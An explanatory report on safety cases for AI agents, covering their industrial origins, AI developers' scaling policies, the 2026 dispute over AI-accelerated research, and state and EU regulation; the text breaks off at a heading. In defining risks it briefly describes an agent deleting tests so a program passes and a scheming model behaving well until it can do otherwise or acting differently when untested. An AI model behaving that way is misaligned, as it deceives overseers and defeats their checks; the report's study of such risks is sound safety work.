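# Safety cases for AI agents: the evidence needed before using them for different purposes

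## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular way. British engineers and regulators developed the method for nuclear plants and later applied it to oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Since 2024, AI researchers, some AI companies and the British government have been adapting it to AI. The system being assessed is increasingly an AI agent, which is an AI model given tools and permissions so that it can carry out tasks over many steps with little human help.

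Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an AI agent takes actions itself. A coding agent can read a company's source code, change it, run it and send the result to a live server, possibly before anyone looks. The harm it can do depends on the model, the passwords it holds, the systems it can reach, and who checks its work and how soon. Whoever wants to use the agent has to judge all of this together, usually before having much experience of it.

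### Why test results are not enough

Test results are the easiest evidence to find on whether an AI agent is safe to use. Developers test a new model on sets of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and publish the scores in a system card, a document released with the model. The scores are useful, but they are not enough to decide the question.

An agent's test score depends on the conditions of the test. Standard tests cap the computing power an agent may use. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that runs many such tests, showed that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A low score under a tight cap may therefore be weak evidence of what the same agent could do for someone who gives it more computing power.

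Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of 100,000. A batch of 1,000 test tasks would miss the problem about 99 times in 100. A company that then gave the agent a million tasks should expect around ten such mistakes.

Even a perfectly reliable test score does not show whether an agent is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose an agent completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks. To justify giving it access to the payroll system, somebody has to explain which harm the tasks stand for, how much risk of that harm is acceptable, and why 12% implies less risk than that. The HSJ, a magazine for British health managers, carried a similar warning that good outcomes in hospitals may come about "by design or by luck", and that people who cannot tell which may feel safer than they are. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026)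 makes the same point about aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers took particular decisions throughout their development to reduce the chance of harm. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

### The definition and its parts

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that gives a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is "safe for a given ...". This definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety guidance, repeats it. Most authors writing about AI who define a safety case start from this wording.

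A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the case must establish. The evidence is what people have observed, measured or calculated. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The context is the application and environment in which the claim holds.

Suppose two parents are deciding whether their nine-year-old may walk to school alone. The child scored nine out of ten on a road-safety quiz, but that test result is weak evidence that the walk is safe. A safety case would claim that the child can walk this route alone on school mornings without serious risk from traffic. The argument might be that the route crosses only one busy road, that a warden staffs the crossing there, and that the child always uses it, so the child never has to judge fast traffic alone. The evidence would be a map, the warden's timetable, and the parents' notes from ten mornings when they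 followed a little way behind.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can now point to where the argument might fail. For example, the child may have known that the parents were watching, or there may be nobody to replace the warden on sick days. If the family moves house, the case no longer applies because its context has changed, even though the quiz score is the same.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) outlines the same parts of a safety case for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It calls the claim the "objectives" and the context the "scope".

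| Part | The walk to school | A public AI system, after Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The child can walk alone without serious risk from traffic | The yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million |
| Context | This route, on term-time mornings, while a warden staffs the crossing | Anyone with a free account has access; an AI assistant flags suspicious use to staff; developers must write a new case once later improvements exceed a stated margin |
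| Argument | The only busy road has a staffed crossing, and the child always uses it | The system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries, because it stays below certain limits of ability |
| Evidence | Map, timetable, notes from ten mornings | Test reports, expert advice on where the limits belong, results from outside testers, forecasts of later improvement |

The sketch is an illustration, and its writers do not claim that a real case of this shape would be sound. It does show what they consider the defining feature of a safety case, which is that it argues about outcomes. An example of such a claim is "The system does not pose unacceptable risk." The statement "We tested the system with the best available techniques" describes a process, and it may or may not support that claim.

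Real cases have more layers than either column shows, because each claim usually rests on smaller ones. An example in the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* begins with the claim that aircrew are competent for their tasks. The argument is that they have the right qualifications, fly often enough to stay in practice, and are periodically assessed by examiners. Flying logbooks support the part about practice. But a logbook is only good evidence if people keep it up to date, so the example also requires proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month. Similarly, if an agent must ask a person before each risky action, a log of approvals is weak evidence without proof that the approvers read what they approved.

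Tim Kelly, a University of York researcher whose work the Military Aviation Authority draws on heavily, observed that people tend to neglect the argument. They gather evidence but don't explain how it shows safety, and in Kelly's phrase "evidence without argument is unexplained", however much of it there is. Kelly also distinguished the safety case, which is the whole argument and all its supporting material, from the safety case report, which summarises it. Boards and regulators normally read the report.

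A safety case is like a case argued in court, except that there is no presumption of innocence, so the system counts as unsafe until the case shows otherwise.

### Origins in nuclear power, oil and aviation

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews the use of safety cases in six British industries and traces the legal requirement for them to a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act, which followed in 1959 and was revised in 1965, introduced licences that required operators to produce a safety case.

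Most other industries continued to follow detailed rules. Regulators wrote these piecemeal, often after an accident exposed a danger, and companies demonstrated safety by showing that they complied. The rules lagged behind new technology, and a company could satisfy all of them without understanding the dangers of its plant. In 1974 the Health and Safety at Work Act moved British law towards setting goals and leaving companies to work out how to meet them.

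On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator prepare a safety case and submit it to a regulator, and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Barrell (1992), who headed the body that would enforce the new rules, explained them in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Chemical plants on land already had to submit safety reports, but those reports only had to give certain information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator then had to accept or refuse the demonstration. "The burden of proof remains with the duty-holder", Barrell wrote, meaning that the company had to show it had taken every reasonably practicable measure. A system card is more like the onshore reports, because it provides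 information and readers must judge for themselves whether that information shows that the system is safe.

The regulator still had a large job after the burden moved to the operator. Barrell's division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, and it planned to have about 400 by 1994.

Aviation took up the method unevenly. Safety cases became the standard approach in European air traffic management, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). When the European agency Eurocontrol wanted to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, it had to show that the change would meet a technical target of no more than 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, as Aviation Today (2002) reported. Eurocontrol set up equipment to monitor the heights at which aircraft actually flew, and produced one safety case before the change and another after it. Certifying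 an airliner, however, does not require a safety case, and airliners have extremely low accident rates.

Sujan and colleagues advise caution about safety cases. They found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. Industries adopted the method because stating one's reasoning seemed better than leaving it unstated. The method can also fail badly. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, and it lost one of them over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 was scathing about that safety case and about "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper" in general. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. The record supports using safety cases to make reasoning open to inspection, but not treating the existence of one as evidence of safety.

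### How the method reached AI

In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how an AI developer might write a safety case. They focused on catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and observed that these could come from human misuse, from an AI system acting on its own, or from both together. Under their approach, the developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe, in a stated setting and over a stated period, is below a threshold such as 0.1%. They sorted the possible arguments by type, beginning with the argument that a system is unable to do the harm.

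Several terms for these sources of harm recur throughout the field. Misuse is harm that results from a person using the agent for a harmful purpose, as when a thief has a coding agent write software that steals passwords. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer and user did not intend. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. A model is scheming if it covertly pursues aims that conflict with those of its developer or user, for example by deliberately behaving well until it has a good opportunity to do otherwise. Agents also do damage through simple mistakes, without anyone having a bad aim.

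An AI agent is very different from an oil platform because it might scheme. A relief valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is present, so a test of the valve is good evidence of how it will behave later. For a capable model, the safety case has to argue that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues argued for using safety cases in AI governance. Frontier AI changes quickly, and developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, so detailed rules are hard to write and soon go out of date. With a safety case, the developer chooses its own methods but must justify them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that judging a safety case takes expertise and discretion, and that the documents may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to see whether the regulator has done its job. A safety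 case covers one system, whereas a scaling policy, a developer's published rules linking what its models can do to the safeguards required, covers all of the company's frontier models.

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had announced its own programme two months earlier. It argued that the models of 2024 lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing weak abilities were enough to rule those risks out. Much more capable models might need other arguments and evidence. Once a model is able to do harm, the developer must argue that safeguards would stop the harm or that the model would not attempt it, and a test of ability does not establish either. AISI wanted to start on those arguments well before anyone needed them, partly because researchers disagreed widely, including over whether capable models would try to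 subvert their controls.

### Sketches, templates and full cases

Much of this work is preparatory. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a February 2025 post on the institute's website, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues distinguish sketches from templates. A sketch is a best guess at how the argument for a particular system would go, while a template is a rough argument that a developer can fill in for its own system. They added that nobody yet knew how to write "full and correct" safety cases for frontier AI, and they listed how to word the top-level claim as one of the open questions.

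In November 2024, AISI published a template for one part of a safety case, the argument that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a training method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a library of reusable patterns for claims, arguments and evidence.

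Specialists from the older industries have criticised the AI literature on safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that it mostly treats a safety case as something to write when a model is finished and awaiting release, whereas engineers elsewhere begin it with the design and maintain it until the system is retired. They also found a template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two, which is the omission Kelly had warned about. The missing argument is easy to add, but starting the safety case at the design stage is harder, particularly for an organisation that buys an agent and had no say in how the developer trained the model.

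A full safety case needs a specific system, a specific setting and actual results. A sketch may assume results that do not exist yet, and a template leaves blanks for them. Both help people write a case, but neither gives a decision-maker grounds for deploying an agent.

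## When a safety case is required: capability thresholds, scaling policies and law

A full safety case takes a lot of work to write, and many everyday uses of an AI agent do not justify the effort. Developers of frontier models mostly decide when to do this work by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires more evidence or stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon.

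A threshold determines when more evidence is due, and a safety case explains why the evidence is sufficient. Similarly, if a bridge has a limit of 40 tonnes, a haulier with a 60-tonne load needs an engineer to assess whether the bridge will hold before crossing.

It is hard to measure what an AI model can do. A developer that wants to avoid the extra work required above a capability threshold has to show that its model is below the threshold. To do this it needs an inability argument, which is an argument that the agent cannot cause the harm even if it or its user tries. The evidence comes from tests, and a model may score low only because the test tightly limited its computing power. The developer usually runs the tests itself, even though it would have to do the extra work if the model turned out to be above the threshold.

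### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first scaling policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic has changed its policy more than once, and the policy's history shows how hard it is to tie a duty to a capability threshold.

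The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required stricter protections for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections for that level were ready.

In October 2024 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to define the capabilities that cause concern separately from the safeguards they require. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because these might miss new dangers. Staff instead had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists safety case methods as an inspiration for these changes.

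The policy's rule on automated AI research came closest to requiring a safety case. An agent that does research inside an AI company could speed up the development of every other dangerous capability, and it might have a chance to tamper with the training of later models. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. In March 2025 Anthropic named this threshold AI R&D-4 and set a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

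Anthropic soon had trouble telling whether its models had crossed the thresholds. In May 2025 it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but it applied its third level of protection to the model because it could no longer rule this out.

The research threshold caused the same difficulty. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. In effect it wrote much of the argument that crossing the threshold would have required. That is sensible when the measurement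 is unclear, because the argument is useful whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It also replaced the duty to write an affirmative case on misalignment with a recommendation that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at certain thresholds. Anthropic does not promise to follow that recommendation on its own.

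The new policy introduced risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses the risks from its models and explains the reasoning. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, and they have to explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap publicly lists goals for better protection, but Anthropic calls these goals non-binding.

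Ambiguous thresholds were one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. The company also found that listing the exact protections for future levels of ability was "overly rigid", and it now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make. Its main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one triggered very costly measures.

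Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones, but they still fault the company for letting people believe that the commitment to pause was binding. They disliked version 3.0 at first but changed their minds, mainly because of the risk reports and the roadmap.

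Both sides have a point, but the change matters to anyone who wants to rely on a safety case. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop the model if it could not make the argument. Under the new one, it can conclude that the risk is high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and still comply with the policy. If the explanation relies heavily on the risks that other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, must also approve it.

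The first risk report also showed how weak a self-written argument can be. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

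### The policy in force at the end of 2026

Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, is still in force. The policy has four thresholds, and for each one Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what argument it thinks every frontier developer should have to make.

| Threshold | What crosses it | The argument recommended for all developers |
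|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model gives significant help to people with basic technical training | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New chemical and biological weapons | A model can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same holds for well-funded attackers |
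| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Systems that people rely on heavily have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI dramatically accelerates progress | No outsider or employee gains significant help towards a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

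The third threshold is the most relevant to AI agents because it depends on both how people use a system and what it can do. The same model might be below the threshold as a chatbot and above it as an agent that reviews code throughout an AI company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this threshold through eight main claims about the chance of misalignment and the safeguards against it.

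The "strong argument" in the right-hand column is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. Anthropic commits to requiring such an argument only when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In that situation, it promises to delay development and deployment until it makes the argument or loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments, Anthropic promises to match their overall standard of protection. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

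External review is compulsory when a risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. The reviewing organisation must have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it sees the report with almost no redactions. Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise the company publicly, but they cannot make it change a decision.

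### The dispute over AI-accelerated research

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and METR tried to work out whether the company had crossed the fourth threshold. The test was whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace of progress as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Because yearly gains multiply, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, and an 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because progress also depends on other things.

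To meet the threshold, the pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

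Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

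METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

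METR published its own measurements the same day. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

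| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

We cannot tell from these data whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of two, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty and the threshold lies well inside the main confidence interval. More test results might not help, because the answer depends heavily on how the analyst treats them. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR thought this might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than competitors'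 models. The tests are also becoming less informative, since the newest models already score near the top on many of them.

The other conditions add more uncertainty. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the main estimate, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR also thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If that period counts as fast progress without significant help from AI, it raises the baseline, and models have to improve even faster to count as a doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

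Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious problem for any safety case about automated research, because the facts that show how fast a company is progressing are often the ones its competitors most want to know.

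On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the document released with its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner observed, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

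Anthropic was right to count its expectations. Test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and on 2 November Anthropic had admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

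The dispute also shows why a threshold should put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. If a model counts as below the threshold until somebody proves otherwise, a developer with poor measurements may never have to make a safety case. A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold should therefore act as if it has, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

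Crossing the threshold had limited consequences under Anthropic's policy. The company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour. It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests for misalignment, and risk reports with outside review. It can continue work without first making a strong argument for safety, unless it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

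On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since April its policy had stated explicitly that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The strongest measure Anthropic took that month was therefore discretionary under its policy.

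### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability levels. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

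That difference is important for agents because a company normally uses a new model internally before releasing it. If safeguards are required only at release, the company may have used the agent on its own systems for weeks without them.

In August 2026 the Critical level came into use for cybersecurity, and OpenAI began rewriting the framework. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule after trying to apply it. But outsiders find it hard to tell whether the old rule was mistaken or merely inconvenient, particularly if the company does not publish the argument that the old rule would have required. Anthropic also faced suspicion in February that it had revised a rule because the rule was inconvenient.

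The two companies also set different thresholds. Anthropic's version 3.0 has no category for cyberattacks, although Williams and Freund note that earlier versions listed them only as an ability under assessment. For automated research, OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the Critical level at either a superhuman research agent or the production of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, so a company could cross it while still far below OpenAI's Critical level.

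Google DeepMind links thresholds to safety cases most directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels in areas including cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. Under the third version, published in September 2025, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case before general release, and an internal body must judge the case adequate. Google DeepMind extended the approach to large-scale internal use of models with the most advanced AI research abilities.

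This works like the bridge example. Reaching the threshold triggers an argument, and whether the model goes ahead depends on that argument. OpenAI now has rules for reviewing safety cases too. In both companies, however, the people who judge the argument work for the company that wants to use the model.

### California, New York and the European Union

Laws have begun to require some of what companies used to promise voluntarily. Williams and Freund observe that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for these laws, which partly explains why the laws are so similar. All of them use computing power as the test for which developers are covered, because it is much easier to measure than a model's capabilities, though it is a cruder guide to how dangerous the model is.

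| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Large developers, defined in much the same way | Companies that sign it and have models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
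| When it applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the EU gained powers to enforce the underlying law in August 2026 |
| Main documents | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | A published safety framework and related disclosures | A safety framework and a detailed report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office |
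| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and each violation of the law can cost them up to $1 million.

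SB 53's requirements do not amount to a safety case. A developer has to describe its thresholds and summarise its risk assessments, but the state does not decide whether the thresholds are in the right place, and the developer does not have to convince an official that the model is safe. The law is therefore closer to the old British rules for onshore chemical plants than to the offshore regime that followed Piper Alpha.

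The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have needed something like a safety case to be confident that it was complying. The governor and the legislature then agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53.

The EU Code of Practice comes much closer to requiring a safety case. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that signs the code must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, including measurable levels of model ability. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. Its report on the model must justify that judgement in detail, including safety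 margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

Such a report contains all the parts of a safety case, including the context in which the claim holds. The offshore regime required the regulator's acceptance, but the code does not. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. The AI Office can ask for more information afterwards, and the European Commission can restrict the model or fine the company if it has broken the law.

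All these rules, like the companies' own policies, apply to developers of the largest models and concern very large harms. A bank that buys an agent to handle its payroll has no duties under any of them, even though a mistake could leave thousands of people unpaid. The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk uses, which depend on what a system is for. In most other cases, the buyer has to decide when to require a safety case. Permissions are a better trigger than test scores because the buyer controls them and can measure them exactly. For example, the buyer might require a new safety case whenever an agent gains the power to move money, change live systems or act without a person's approval.

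### Thresholds shared between companies

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies adopt shared thresholds. This would address the problem that Anthropic gave as its main reason for weakening its commitments, because a developer that stopped at an agreed threshold could expect its competitors to stop there too. Shared thresholds would also help buyers and regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI currently define the threshold for automated research differently, so outsiders have to read both policies to understand what each company means when it says a model is below it.

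Companies would find it easier to agree on a numerical threshold than to determine whether they had crossed it. METR had far better access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get, and it still could not say with confidence whether the pace had doubled. Companies that shared a threshold would also need to agree on which tests count, what the baseline is, and what happens when the answer is uncertain. Someone independent would have to see each company's confidential data. Otherwise each company could interpret its own results generously, even under the same threshold.

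Anthropic's policy recommends a more ambitious version of this idea, in which third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate, preferably under national laws with similar standards of evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough if research keeps speeding up. Faster research leaves less time to write and check a safety case between models.

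## Stating the claim: which agent, what purpose, how much risk

An organisation should begin a safety case by writing the top-level claim, the statement that the rest of the case has to establish. The claim should specify the system, its use, the period covered, the harm and the tolerable risk, which is the highest probability of that harm the decision-maker will accept. A claim such as "Our coding agent is safe" omits the period, the harm and the tolerable risk.

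*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller example for an imaginary robotics company. The claim is that the company's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The agent's code will stay in the company's robots long after the three months, so the claim covers harm over the whole life of the products.

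A safety claim about an agent holds only in a particular deployment context, meaning the agent's purpose, users, permissions, environment and safeguards. Describing that context is most of the work of stating the claim.

### A claim too vague to check

Barrett also led an outside review of Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm through scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company did not define "severe harm" in the case. It had written elsewhere that deciding which harms are severe "is the purview of society". The reviewers replied that society has not agreed on a definition, so the developer has to state which harms its case covers. They had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths,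 or thousands of casualties in a single incident. A company that cannot tolerate a $10 million loss would learn little from even a true claim about harm on that scale.

The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. These ambiguities matter because tests of a model without tools are poor evidence about an agent that can change Android's code.

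Six people worked on the review over three months, for a total of about four person-months. They said that if they had been in close contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. They also found the case more explicit than most public justifications for deploying frontier models, so the others are probably even harder to check.

### Drawing the boundary

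The system description starts with the exact model version, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the agent's permissions. Barrett and colleagues treat a change to any of these as a new configuration. After an update, the agent may still suggest changes to the product's code, but it cannot add them until the company retests the agent.

The boundary should also include every safeguard and person the argument relies on. If the argument is that engineers will catch bad code, the boundary should include the engineers, their workload and their authority to refuse a change. In the robotics example, the checks on the agent's code and the physical limits on the robots are inside the boundary. The basic model as supplied, the internet and the company's other departments are outside it, so the case relies on them without showing that they are safe. A reader needs to see both lists,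 because a failure outside the boundary can still make the claim false.

The writer then states the purpose and what it excludes. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that this statement has to cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. They found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

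Narrowing the purpose can make an otherwise impossible safety case feasible. In the robotics example, the first proposal was to let the whole company use the agent. That claim could not be supported, so use was limited to the staff who develop product code. If only a written policy stops the safety engineers from using the agent, some of them may use it anyway, and the safety case lists undetected use of this kind as a remaining doubt. Refusing those engineers an account would be much stronger evidence that they don't use it.

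### Finding out what could go wrong

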